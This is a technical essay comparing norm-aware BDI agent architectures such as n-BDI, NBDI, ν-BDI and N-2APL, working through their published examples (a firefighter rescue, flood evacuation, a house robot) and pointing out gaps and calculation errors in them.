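Suppose the robot's desire to have the front door locked has degree 0.3 and its aversion to this has degree 0.6, perhaps because it often has to go outside. If the obligation has degree 0.7, the positive desire rises to 0.7 and the negative one falls to 0.3. A prohibition strengthens the negative desire and, where necessary, weakens the positive one.

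The degree ρ is the average of two scores. One combines the evidence that the norm exists and is active. The other represents the agent's motive to comply, and different kinds of agent calculate it differently. For an egoist, the motive score is 1 if the agent already wants C and 0 if it doesn't. If the evidence score is 0.9, an egoist with no desire for C still has an instance of degree 0.45. The average therefore does not guarantee that egoists accept only norms that benefit their goals, which is how Criado and colleagues describe them.

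Norm instances then have to pass a coherence test based on a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard. The agent represents its beliefs, norms and norm instances as a network, with positive links between items that support each other and negative links between items that conflict. It divides the items into an accepted set and a rejected set, keeping positively linked items together and negatively linked items apart as far as possible, and giving stronger links more weight. Only accepted instances produce desires.

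An obligation and a prohibition with the same content conflict to the degree of the weaker one. For example, an obligation of degree 0.7 and a prohibition of degree 0.4 have a link of −0.4. Criado and colleagues treat conflicts involving permissions as milder, so a permission of degree 0.7 and a prohibition of degree 0.4 have a link of 1 − (0.7 + 0.4), or −0.1.

In *Reasoning About Norm Compliance*, an extended abstract, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2011) reverse the order. The agent first internalises every applicable norm, as if it were going to obey them all, and then uses coherence to remove some of the resulting desires and norms. Its other goals therefore affect which norms it keeps, whereas the 2010 coherence test covered only beliefs, norms and instances.

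### How strong is one desire?

*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, a later paper by Criado, Argente and colleagues, presents a simpler version with a complete worked example. This version has one kind of desire, and a prohibition of C produces an ordinary desire for not-C. It has no permissions, because everything is permitted by default, and the agent doesn't use coherence.

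In the example, a firefighter is in a burning building. A norm obliges firefighters to abort a rescue when it becomes too risky, and the norm expires when the fire is out. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Salience.** Three experts rate the importance of the norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to experts who disagree with the others, so the three ratings have weights of 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675. The weighted average is 0.64, compared with a plain average of 0.58.
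2. **Relevance.** The agent believes to degree 0.5 that the rescue is risky and to degree 1 that it is acting as a firefighter. It multiplies these by the salience: 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
3. **Willingness.** The agent averages how desirable the consequences of complying are, weighted by their probability, and subtracts the same average for breaking the norm. It wants its own survival and the victims' survival to degree 1 each and is indifferent to aborting as such. If it aborts, it has a 0.5 chance of surviving. If it continues, it has a 0.25 chance of saving another victim.
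4. **Strength.** The agent multiplies relevance by willingness.

In the third step, the act of aborting or continuing also counts in the average. It is certain, so it has a weight of 1, but the agent is indifferent to it, so its value is 0:

- average for complying: 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33
- average for breaking the norm: 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20
- willingness: 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13

This exceeds the compliance threshold, which is 0.05 in the example, so the norm produces a desire to abort:

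strength = 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04

One line of the published calculation has 0.01 in place of 0.13, but the result of 0.04 is correct.

The threshold applies to willingness, not to the strength of the desire, so a very weak desire can pass. In the example, the firefighter then drops its intention to continue and forms an intention to abort. Criado and colleagues explain this by saying that the agent has a plan for aborting, but they give no calculation showing why a desire of degree 0.04 should displace an intention of degree 1.

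The norm in the example carries no sanction. If the firefighter were certain to receive a sanction that it rejected completely, the average for breaking the norm would fall from 0.20 to −0.33. Willingness would then be 0.67 and the strength of the desire 0.21, about five times as high, although the norm would be no more important or relevant.

### The fire-rescue simulations

Criado and colleagues tested this version in a simulated building, represented as a square grid. The fire starts in one random cell and spreads to another free cell at every step. A single firefighter starts at the door and carries out victims one at a time. The researchers varied the length of the grid's sides from 3 to 10 cells, as well as the width of the door and the number of victims, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination.

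The simulations included an agent without norms, an agent with a fixed rule and three n-BDI agents. The agent without norms never aborts. The fixed-rule agent leaves when more than 0.31 of the neighbouring cells are on fire. The n-BDI agents use the willingness calculation with a threshold of 0.08. The "empathetic" agent values its own life and the victims' lives equally, the "coward" gives the victims half the weight it gives itself, and the "brave" agent gives itself half the weight it gives the victims. The researchers chose both thresholds by running preliminary simulations and picking the values that gave the best results.

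Victim survival is the number of victims who survive, as a percentage of the average number who can be rescued in that kind of building. Success is victim survival multiplied by firefighter survival.

| Agent | Victim survival | Firefighter survival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed rule | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
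| Coward n-BDI | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The empathetic agent scored 3.6 percentage points higher than the fixed-rule agent, a 5.7% relative improvement. Criado and colleagues call this improvement small and attribute its size to using a single firefighter. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The coward agent matched the fixed-rule agent on survival and saved more victims. The brave agent did much worse overall than the fixed-rule agent, so the architecture helps only with suitable desires.

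Criado and colleagues conclude that their more expressive reasoning about norms adapts better to a changing environment. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because the n-BDI agents also had more information. They considered the distance to the door, the distance to nearby victims and whether they were already carrying someone, while the fixed rule depended only on neighbouring flames. A fixed rule that used the same information might have done as well without any representation of norms. The simulations also involved only one norm, an obligation with constant salience, so they did not test prohibitions, conflicts between norms or the effect of new expert opinions.

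### After the norm expires

The duty to keep the door locked ends when the owner comes home, but Tufiş and Ganascia's pseudocode has steps for adding instances and desires and none for removing them. An instance contains only a modality and a content, so the robot would have to go back to the abstract norm even to find out when the duty ends.

Tufiş and Ganascia leave unclear whether the robot's desire for a locked door outlasts the duty that produced it. Their options step starts from the agent's existing desires in one place but not in another. If it starts from them, the desire persists after the duty ends, and the robot may lock the door behind the owner every time he steps into the garden. If the agent builds its desires afresh on each pass, the old desire can lapse. But the robot would then have to internalise the norm again on every pass while the owner was out, and the pseudocode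 internalises only new norm instances. Tufiş and Ganascia left the deactivation of norms to future work, where they planned to use coherence.

Criado and colleagues had already used coherence for this purpose in 2010, because their bridge rules can add an item to a context but cannot delete one. As the robot becomes more certain that the owner is back, its belief that he is not back weakens, and so does the support for the instance, which the robot may eventually reject. But the desire is a separate item, and the rule that raised it to 0.7 takes the higher of two values, so the rule can never lower it. The robot has also lost the original value of 0.3, so it could not restore that value. In the 2011 version, the agent deletes an instance when its termination condition holds, and the coherence step can remove desires too, but a leftover desire that fits well with the agent's other goals could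 survive.

The later version comes closest to solving this problem by subtracting the agent's degree of belief in the expiry condition from the relevance of the instance, with a minimum of 0. If the firefighter believes to degree 0.3 that the fire is out, the relevance falls from 0.32 to 0.02, and the strength of any newly calculated desire falls to about 0.003. This would solve the problem if the new value replaced the old one, but Criado and colleagues give replacement rules only for norms and instances, not for the desires that come from them. If willingness has meanwhile dropped below the threshold, the rule produces no new value, and the old desire may remain. The simulations don't test this case, because the fire only spreads and the norm never expires.

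### Telling duty from want

While the owner is out, the robot can look up the duty in its Norm Instance Base, so it knows that it ought to keep the door locked. It may not know whether it would want to do so without the duty. Tufiş and Ganascia store a desire that comes from a norm in the same format as any other desire. For example, R781's initial desires are that it does not love Travis and that Travis is healthy. The first corresponds to its built-in prohibition, but nothing in the desire itself indicates this.

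In the 2010 version of n-BDI, a desire of 0.7 could come from a norm, from the agent's own preferences, or from both. In the later version, failing to track where a desire came from can distort the willingness calculation, because the formula includes how much the agent wants the content of the norm. After the first calculation, the firefighter has a desire of 0.04 to abort, which came from the norm itself. If the agent recalculates with this desire in place, the score for complying rises from 0.33 to 0.36 and the score for breaking the norm falls from 0.20 to 0.17. Willingness rises from 0.13 to 0.19, although neither the fire nor the norm has changed. With further repetitions, willingness levels off at about 0.25 and the desire at about 0.08, nearly double its original strength.

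This effect follows from the published definitions, but Criado and colleagues do not discuss it. It would not have affected their simulations, because they assumed the firefighter had no desire about aborting. A designer could prevent it by recording which norm a desire came from and leaving such desires out of the willingness calculation.

Criado and colleagues might reply that internalisation is meant to remove the distinction. In 2010 they drew on work by Rosaria Conte and others in which an internalised norm becomes part of the agent's identity, and the agent follows it without external enforcement. They acknowledged that their own treatment was simplistic. This idea of internalisation is also hard to reconcile with their later formula, which counts sanctions and rewards among the reasons to comply. A firefighter that aborts because of a penalty has not internalised the norm in Conte's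 sense, even though the architecture stores the result as the agent's own desire.

### Desires that something should not happen

A robot's owner forbids it to let the cat out, and the robot acquires a desire that the cat not be outside. The cat is asleep on the sofa, so this desire is already satisfied. If it becomes an intention, the textbook loop treats it as achieved and drops it, and nothing then prevents the robot from opening the back door ten minutes later. If the loop instead never treats the intention as achieved, the robot can never complete it and may have no plan for it.

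Tufiş and Ganascia do not address this. Their rule for prohibitions is their rule for obligations with a "not" added, and their loop uses the usual test for whether an intention has succeeded.

The 2010 version of n-BDI offers a better solution. Criado and colleagues use negative desires to compare plans, so a forbidden action counts against any plan that includes it. This gives the robot a lasting reason to prefer plans that keep the cat indoors, rather than a goal of keeping the cat out of the garden that it has to complete. The later version has no separate negative desires. In it, a desire from a norm may either produce an intention or help the agent choose between plans for something else. Criado and colleagues do not specify that prohibitions should always work in the second way.

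An agent can use a prohibition to choose between plans only if it can tell which plans would violate it. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues point out that this is easy when a norm forbids an action but difficult when it forbids a state of affairs. The agent must then predict whether a course of action would lead to that state, which standard BDI programming platforms do not support. They suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead. For example, "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board the train without a ticket". They acknowledge that the two are not equivalent but say that the substitution often works. For the house robot, the owner's rule about the cat might become a ban on opening the back door, but that ban would give the robot no reason to close an open window.

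## How norms filter plans and intentions

An agent can also apply a norm, such as the owner's ban on letting the cat out, later in the loop, when it discards options or chooses among plans. BDI designers had a mechanism for discarding options before they applied it to norms.

### The filter of admissibility

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described an architecture for agents that have limited time to reason. Its filter of admissibility compares each new option with the agent's existing intentions and removes the incompatible ones. The agent deliberates only about the options that remain. This saves time as long as checking compatibility is much faster than working out which option is best.

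Suppose the house robot intends to stay on its charger for the next hour. If its owner asks for a beer, the filter removes the option of fetching one before the robot considers it. But the robot should consider leaving the charger if its owner collapses. The architecture therefore has a second mechanism, the filter override, which tests options against conditions set in advance, such as signs of an emergency. If an option triggers the override, the robot deliberates about it even though it conflicts with an intention, and may still decide to stay on the charger.

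An agent with this filter will sometimes miss an option it would have preferred. The designer can reduce this risk by making the override more sensitive, but the agent then spends more time deliberating. This is the same trade-off as between bold and cautious agents.

### When a norm is a plain filter

The simplest way to add norms to this architecture is to treat them like intentions and remove every option that would violate a norm. Dignum and colleagues object that such an agent obeys whenever it can and never decides whether to comply. If the robot is banned from opening the back door, that option is removed before it deliberates, so it cannot weigh the ban against a fire in the kitchen.

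The objection has less force against filtering by intentions, because that filter protects a choice the agent has already made. A norm usually comes from someone else, and unless the agent has decided to accept it, the filter takes the place of that decision. A norm filter could have an override too, which would let the robot consider opening the door during a fire, but the programmer would have to foresee the kinds of cases that should trigger it.

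Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, treat regimented norms as hard constraints and enforced norms as soft constraints. They argue that an agent may do better to break a norm if complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal or following a more important norm. Their planner scores both compliant and non-compliant plans by adding up the values of the goals each plan achieves and subtracting a penalty for each norm it breaks. In their earthquake example, setting up a survivors' camp has a value of 18, and building a shelter too soon after a shock carries a penalty of 5. A plan that achieves only the camp and breaks only this norm has a utility of 13, so the agent will choose it if no other plan scores higher.

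### What the filters remove

Several BDI designs use norms to filter or rank what the agent might do. Normative AgentSpeak(L), which Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck published in 2009, changes the agent's plan library. NoA checks actions, and NBDI checks desires and plans. N-2APL, by Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, schedules plans, and ν-BDI ranks ways of carrying out a plan.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Can the agent knowingly break a norm? |
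|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | The plan library and the norms the agent has accepted | A library without the plans that break prohibitions, with new plans for obligations | Only by declining to accept the norm |
| NoA, basic version | Possible actions and adopted norms | The actions that break no norm | No |
| NoA, extended version | The same | All the actions, with labels on the forbidden ones | Yes |
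| NBDI | Desires and plans with priorities, and the norms the agent means to fulfil | The same desires and plans with new priorities | Yes |
| N-2APL | Plans, and norms with priorities and deadlines | A set of plans to carry out | Yes, in favour of something with a higher priority |
| ν-BDI | Every applicable way of carrying out a plan | The one with the highest utility | Yes, if the plan is valuable enough |

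In Normative AgentSpeak(L), an agent receives norms as ordinary percepts and may ignore them. If it accepts a prohibition, it finds the plans in its library that would violate it and suppresses them while the prohibition is in force. If it accepts an obligation, it adds a plan for fulfilling it, so the norm has an effect even if the library had no suitable plan. The agent decides whether to comply when it accepts the norm, so if it has accepted a prohibition on opening a door and a fire breaks out while the prohibition is in force, the plan for opening the door is unavailable.

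Meneguzzi himself later criticised this design as too coarse. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), he, Rodrigues and other colleagues point out that the design's norms can apply only to one very specific instance of a plan or to all of its instances. A designer who wants to ban some uses of a plan must therefore list them one by one or ban the whole plan. N-Jason, which extends Normative AgentSpeak(L), schedules the agent's intentions by deadline and priority. This helps an agent that has too little time for all its duties, but doesn't make the norms less coarse.

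Accounts of NoA differ. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, report that its agents exclude actions that violate the norms they have adopted, and that a later extension labels these actions instead. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) attributes the labelling to NoA in general and says that it leaves agents free to violate norms deliberately when conflicts arise. The two accounts most likely describe different versions. Imprecise documentation may also contribute to the discrepancy. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, NoA is documented in diagrams, English text and Java code, and Kollingbaum's own thesis lists the lack of a more precise description as a shortcoming.

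Changing a filter to label actions instead of excluding them requires only a small change to the code, but it greatly affects what the agent can do. The agent cannot choose an excluded action for any reason. It can still choose a labelled action, using the label as information. Because the label does not determine the choice, the agent also needs a rule for when to ignore it.

In N-2APL this rule is a set of priorities. To decide which goals to achieve and which norms to meet, the agent looks for the set of plans that best respects their priorities and deadlines. The designer specifies a sanction as part of each norm, and the sanction changes something in the environment if the agent breaks the norm. Meneguzzi and colleagues report that the calculation is tractable and list the restrictions that make it so: norms have no conditions, prohibitions have no deadlines, and there are no contrary-to-duty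 obligations. Without conditions, the owner's rule about locking the front door while he is out would need some other mechanism to switch it on and off.

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) returns to plain filters, using them in BDI agents that work alongside human developers. A normative reasoner first checks whether an agent's goals could violate a norm, for example because they involve a prohibited action or would prevent the agent from fulfilling an obligation. The agent then selects or generates only plans that comply with the norms, and the reasoner also checks text and code from the agent's language model. The objection of Dignum and colleagues applies fully to this filtering of plans. A software team may still prefer such agents, since a human can authorise an exception. But if an agent found a serious fault at night,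 when nobody was available to authorise one, it could not skip the required code review to fix the fault, even if every developer would have wanted it to.

### How NBDI breaks a norm

In the worked example from the original NBDI paper (Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, 2011), the agent deliberately breaks a norm. Yan and colleagues are therefore wrong to place NBDI among the designs that prevent violation and to state that its agents select only desires that comply with the norms they have adopted.

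NBDI stores norms in the belief base. An agent "adopts" a norm if the norm is new and is addressed to the agent or its role, so adoption here does not mean acceptance. The agent then generates its desires without considering norms at all, unlike the agent of Tufiş and Ganascia. Norms come in afterwards, when the agent gives each active norm two scores:

- The score for fulfilling it goes up if the norm obliges the agent to do something it already wants, and down if the norm forbids something it wants. Rewards that the agent wants are added.
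- The score for violating it depends on how the punishment would affect the agent's desires.

The agent plans to fulfil the norm if the first score is at least as high as the second, and otherwise plans to violate it.

In the example, an agent is responsible for evacuating aid workers from a dangerous place, and the weather is bad. Neto and colleagues give each desire, reward and punishment a value of 1:

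| Norm | Score for fulfilling | Score for violating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evacuate the workers | +3 | −1 |
| 2. Do not evacuate the workers in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| 3. Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

Taken separately, all three norms are worth fulfilling. But Norms 1 and 2 require opposite things, so the agent compares the two ways to resolve the conflict:

- fulfil Norm 1 and violate Norm 2: 3 + (−2) = 1
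- fulfil Norm 2 and violate Norm 1: −1 + (−1) = −2

The agent first decides to fulfil Norm 1 and violate Norm 2. The filter then applies: Norm 1 raises the priority of the desire to evacuate by 1, and Norm 3 lowers the priority of plans that use helicopters by 1. Norm 2 has no further influence, so the agent evacuates the workers in bad weather without helicopters, even though Norm 2 prohibits it.

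The scores in this example do not quite follow from the published algorithm. All the punishments are obligations to hand back troops or helicopters. The algorithm counts such an obligation in favour of violation if the agent already wanted to do what it requires, and as 0 otherwise. If the agent does not want to hand anything back, all three scores for violating should therefore be 0. Norm 2 would then fail at the first comparison, because −1 is less than 0. The agent would break Norm 2 either way, but under the published algorithm the threat of losing helicopters would not affect its decision.

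An NBDI agent can also break a norm that it has decided to fulfil, because the filter changes the priorities of desires without removing any. For example, a forbidden desire whose priority drops from 5 to 4 still outranks a permitted desire with a priority of 3.

Obligations have the opposite weakness. Suppose the house robot must report breakages but has no desire to report anything. It may well classify the obligation as a norm to fulfil, but the filter can only raise the priority of desires the robot already has, and no earlier step has created a desire to report. The norm can make a difference only if a plan for another purpose happens to include a report. Castelfranchi's point about inducing new goals applies here.

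The evidence for NBDI is the evacuation example, which its designers implemented on a platform called Normative Jason. In 2011 they were planning an experiment to compare NBDI with other approaches. *Developing Goal-Oriented Normative Agents*, the revised version that Neto, da Silva and de Lucena published in 2013, has the same algorithms and example but no comparison.

### Adjusting a plan instead of discarding it

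A plan usually contains variables. "Evacuate area X to area Y" is one plan, but it can send people to many places. If two of those places are unsafe, suppressing the whole plan would prevent the agent from evacuating anyone. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by letting norms restrict the values a plan's variables may take.

Like NBDI, ν-BDI keeps its norms in the belief base, so the architecture doesn't need a separate store for them. It creates norm instances much as Tufiş and Ganascia's agent does, but stores them in the belief base with the norms. ν-BDI also adds a constraint on the norm's variables, such as X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3.

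In the 2012 version, the agent goes through its plans step by step and attaches the constraints of any active norm that covers the step. For an obligation it attaches the constraint as it stands. For a prohibition it attaches the negation. Suppose area 2 is flooding and the agent has this plan:

1. isolate area 2
2. evacuate people from area 2 to area Y
3. reroute traffic from area 2 through area Z

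Areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, and there is a prohibition on evacuating people to unsafe areas. There is also an obligation to reroute traffic through a nearby area, which the norm defines as X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3. With X = 2, the annotated plan has these limits:

- Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6
- 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5

The agent can still use the plan, for example by sending people to area 4 and traffic through area 5. If the filter could only keep or suppress the whole plan, the agent would have to either risk violating a norm or not evacuate anyone.

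The published rule for negation fails when a prohibition has more than one constraint. Suppose the agent must not evacuate people to any area Y from 3 to 6, so the constraints are 3 ≤ Y and Y ≤ 6. Areas below 3 or above 6 are permitted. But the rule negates each constraint and requires both results, Y < 3 and Y > 6, which no area can satisfy. The agent would then discard the plan, which is what the method was meant to prevent. Joining the negated constraints with "or" would correct this.

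Meneguzzi and colleagues recognise that an agent that accepts only plans with satisfiable annotations cannot choose to violate a norm. It also takes the first compliant plan it finds, even if another would fulfil more obligations. They therefore add a second selection method, in which the agent ranks plans by their usefulness, plus a benefit for complying with norms, minus a penalty for violating them.

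### Simulating a plan before choosing it

The annotations come only from norms that are already active. They miss a norm that comes into force halfway through the plan, perhaps because of the plan itself. The 2015 version replaces annotation with a form of look-ahead. For each way of filling in a plan's variables, the agent simulates the steps on a copy of its beliefs, updates its norm instances after each step, and counts how many norms it has fulfilled and violated by the end. The utility of the option p is:

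utility(p) = base utility(p) + (f × w_f) − (v × w_v)

Here f is the number of norms fulfilled, v is the number violated, and w_f and w_v are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. The base utility is the value of achieving the plan's goal.

Simulation also lets the agent check norms about states of affairs, something Winikoff and colleagues identified as difficult for standard BDI platforms. However, the programmer has to describe the effects of every action, and the agent assumes that its actions always succeed.

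In the worked example of Meneguzzi and colleagues, there are five areas and area 1 is flooding. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to area Y and deploy emergency services from area Z, where Y and Z are low-risk areas and Y is less than Z. Two norms apply:

- It is forbidden to evacuate people to an unsafe area.
- Once a high-risk area X is clear of people, it is obligatory to deploy emergency services to it from an area Z with X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3.

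At the start no area counts as unsafe. But isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the plan's own first step brings the prohibition into force. Evacuating area 1 then activates the obligation, which requires Z to be 2, 3 or 4. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the published results are as follows:

| Evacuate to (Y) | Deploy from (Z) | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
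| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent selects the only option that complies with both norms, which is to evacuate people to area 3 and deploy emergency services from area 4.

However, the only emergency worker in the agent's beliefs in the example is Lee, who is in area 3, so deploying from area 4 sends nobody. By the paper's definitions, the action has no effect, area 1 is never secured, and area 2 never becomes safe again. The prohibition is then still in force at the end of the plan, so it does not yet count as fulfilled, and the option should score 1 instead of 2. The option still ranks first because the obligation concerns the act of deploying, which the agent has performed.

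Only the option in the first row of the table brings Lee to area 1, and it evacuates people to an unsafe area. An agent would choose it if the base utility reflected whether help arrived. For example, if arrival were worth 3, this option would score 3 and the compliant one at most 2. The agent would knowingly break the prohibition, since it would have recorded the violation in the simulation before choosing the plan.

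The designer can also turn the same formula into a plain filter by setting the base utility and the weight of a fulfilment to 0 and rejecting every option with a negative score. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that this leaves the agent no choice and may make some goals impossible. A less strict agent could reject only options that exceed a certain number of violations. Both methods give every violation the same weight, so two trivial violations count for more than one serious one. Separate weights for each norm, like those of Engesser and Ciabattoni, would correct this, but the designer would have to choose more numbers.

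An obligation counts as violated only if it expires during the plan. If the house robot must lock the door by midnight and is choosing a plan for the next ten minutes, a plan that ignores the door doesn't count as a violation. This is reasonable for one plan, because the robot can lock the door later. But the robot may make the same choice every ten minutes until it no longer has time to lock the door.

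Meneguzzi and colleagues describe the scenario as part of an empirical evaluation in a running system, and conclude that the method keeps the computation needed to reason about norms within reasonable bounds. They report only the six utilities in the table, for one plan and two norms, with no running times or comparison with another design, and they leave a detailed analysis of complexity to future work. The amount of computation could matter, because the agent simulates each option separately. Five areas, one of them flooded, give 6 pairs of Y and Z, but fifty areas would give 1,176. Simulating steps that several options share only once, as they suggest, would reduce the work. Using the 2012 constraints first to rule out values that active norms forbid would also reduce it, but the agent could then no longer choose to break those norms.

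## Obligations that arise only from the decision being made

When a ν-BDI agent simulates a plan, it finds the norms that the plan would bring into force by changing the world. The simulation tracks the agent's beliefs, so it misses obligations that depend on what the agent intends. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a software agent called Al is obliged to do a task for another agent, Bob, and a second norm requires Al to tell Bob if it does not intend to do the task.

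Al has to tell Bob only if it decides against the task, but this duty should affect the decision itself. Suppose skipping the task would do little harm, but Bob would consider Al unreliable if it did so without warning. If Al can't reach Bob, it has a good reason to do the task.

### One cycle too late

Dignum and colleagues use deontic events to signal that an obligation or norm now applies. If Al is obliged to do p when q is true, and comes to believe q, the interpreter adds a deontic event for p to the queue. Al then looks for plans that respond to it.

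They call the norm about telling Bob an introspective norm, because its condition concerns Al's own intentions. In simplified notation:

N(Bob is told | O(task) ∧ ¬I(task))

This means that Bob should be told if Al is obliged to do the task but does not intend to. Al can use such a norm only if the language it stores norms in can refer to Al's intentions.

Now suppose that Al deals with the obligation in one cycle and with any new events in the next. As an invented example, doing the task carries a penalty of 3 for the effort, skipping it a penalty of 1, and leaving Bob uninformed a penalty of 10. In the first cycle Al compares 3 with 1 and decides to skip the task. The norm's condition holds only after this decision, so the deontic event for telling Bob arrives in the second cycle. This does no harm if Al can easily send Bob a message. If it cannot reach Bob, its total penalty is 11 instead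 of 3, and it must either accept this or undo its commitment. A cautious agent, which reconsiders after every action, would make the same mistake but notice it sooner.

The norm's condition also needs more care than Dignum and colleagues give it. They say that Al does not need to tell Bob until it commits to not meeting its obligation. Read literally, though, the norm applies whenever Al does not intend to do the task, which includes the time before Al has considered it. Al would then have to warn Bob as soon as the obligation arises, even if it may be about to accept the task. A designer would have to record a decision against the task separately from the absence of an intention to do it.

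### Duties that follow from a broken duty

Al's duty to tell Bob resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* includes a very similar example: if she will not keep her promise to him, she ought to call him.

The duty to tell Bob, however, depends on Al's intention, not on a violation. Al might intend to do the task and fail, which would violate the obligation without triggering the duty to tell Bob. It might also decide against the task, tell Bob, then change its mind and do the task, without violating the obligation. Dignum and colleagues use "contrary-to-duty" only to describe a feature of their logic.

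They needed that feature because contrary-to-duty obligations cause trouble in standard deontic logic. The encyclopedia's main example is a promise, made on Monday, to help a friend on Friday. The two friends always meet on Saturdays. Let k mean that you keep the promise and a that you apologise on Saturday for breaking it:

1. Ok: you ought to keep the promise.
2. O(k → ¬a): it ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise.
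3. ¬k → Oa: if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise.
4. ¬k: you do not keep it.

The first two statements imply O¬a, and the last two imply Oa. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, although the four statements seem consistent in ordinary language. Removing the rule against conflicting obligations doesn't solve the problem, because the logic still implies O(k ∧ a), that you ought to keep the promise and also apologise for breaking it.

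Dignum and colleagues use a logic that ranks situations instead. According to *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory*, p ought to be true given q if two conditions hold: no situation with q but without p is preferred to one with both, and p is true in the preferred situations with q. Suppose it is best for Al to do the task, second best to skip it and tell Bob, and worst to skip it silently. Al then ought to do the task, because that is best overall. If Al skips the task, it ought to tell Bob, because that is the best remaining option, and this obligation does not contradict the first.

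The ranking does not determine when Al should consider the second obligation. Andrew Jones and José Carmo distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones, which depend on what the people involved have decided to do. In the promise example, once you have decided to break the promise, your ideal obligation is to keep it and not apologise, but your actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these should guide action. Al has also not decided yet, so if it acts only on actual obligations, it will find out about the duty to tell Bob only after deciding against the task. It needs to know beforehand which obligations each choice would make actual.

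### The modified interpreter

Dignum and colleagues provide this information through potential deontic events. A potential deontic event is a signal for an obligation or norm that would become applicable only if the agent chose a certain option. The modified interpreter works as follows:

1. Select events. The agent takes the most important events from the queue, possibly several at once.
2. Add potential deontic events. The agent applies its introspective norms to the selected events and adds the events that result. It then applies the norms to the enlarged set, and so on. This repeated application is called a closure.
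3. Generate options. Each option is a set of plans that the agent could intend at the same time. The agent leaves out plans that it cannot carry out together. It includes a response to a potential event only in options where the norm would apply.
4. Deliberate. The agent chooses one of these sets according to its preferences among norms and obligations.
5. Update intentions and act, as in the original interpreter.

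Step 2 is new, but it would achieve little without the change to step 3. The original interpreter treated each option as a single plan, so it could not compare "skip the task and tell Bob" with "skip the task and say nothing".

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, use Al's case to argue that an agent has to compare whole sets of this kind. Methods for resolving conflicts in other areas of AI usually look for the smallest set of items that clash. If Al owes incompatible tasks to two agents, that set contains only the two obligations, so Al would resolve the conflict without considering the duty to tell. BOID avoids this with feedback loops that work out the effects of a choice before the agent commits to it.

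### Al, Bob and Chris

In the full example, Al gathers information for other agents in an organisation. It has agreed to do one task for Bob, its boss, and another for Chris, a co-worker. Its obligations to Bob rank above those to Chris. Both obligations begin to apply at the same time, and Al cannot meet both.

Without the norm about telling people, Al has three options: do Bob's task, do Chris's task, or do nothing. Dignum and colleagues call an agent socially responsible if its decisions are consistent with the ranking of its norms and obligations. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task.

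They then add a general introspective norm: if you have an obligation to do a task for someone and don't intend to do it, you should ensure that they are told. Step 2 now produces two potential deontic events, one for telling Bob and one for telling Chris. Al could combine its three original options with four ways of telling (Bob, Chris, both or neither), which makes twelve. But in four of the twelve, Al would announce that it was not going to do a task that it was in fact going to do. Removing these leaves eight:

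| | Task Al does | Whom Al tells | What Al fails to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's | Chris | Chris's task |
| 2 | Bob's | Nobody | Chris's task, telling Chris |
| 3 | Chris's | Bob | Bob's task |
| 4 | Chris's | Nobody | Bob's task, telling Bob |
| 5 | Neither | Bob and Chris | Both tasks |
| 6 | Neither | Bob | Both tasks, telling Chris |
| 7 | Neither | Chris | Both tasks, telling Bob |
| 8 | Neither | Nobody | Both tasks, telling Bob, telling Chris |

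A socially responsible Al chooses option 1 if nothing else influences it. The last column, which is not in the original example, makes this easy to check. Options 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 all involve the failure in option 1 and at least one more. Option 4 likewise involves the failure in option 3 and at least one more. This leaves option 1, which fails Chris, and option 3, which fails Bob, and the obligation to Bob ranks higher.

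Dignum and colleagues then add a norm against overburdening coworkers who are under severe personal stress, which they interpret in part as a norm to meet one's obligations to those coworkers. If Al believes that Chris is under stress, option 1 violates this norm too. Dignum and colleagues assume that the new norm is not objectively ranked against the others, so a socially responsible Al may now choose either option 1 or option 3, depending on its own preferences. They treat such differences in preference as part of an agent's personality. The options are the same as before, but changing one belief about Chris is enough to make option 3 acceptable.

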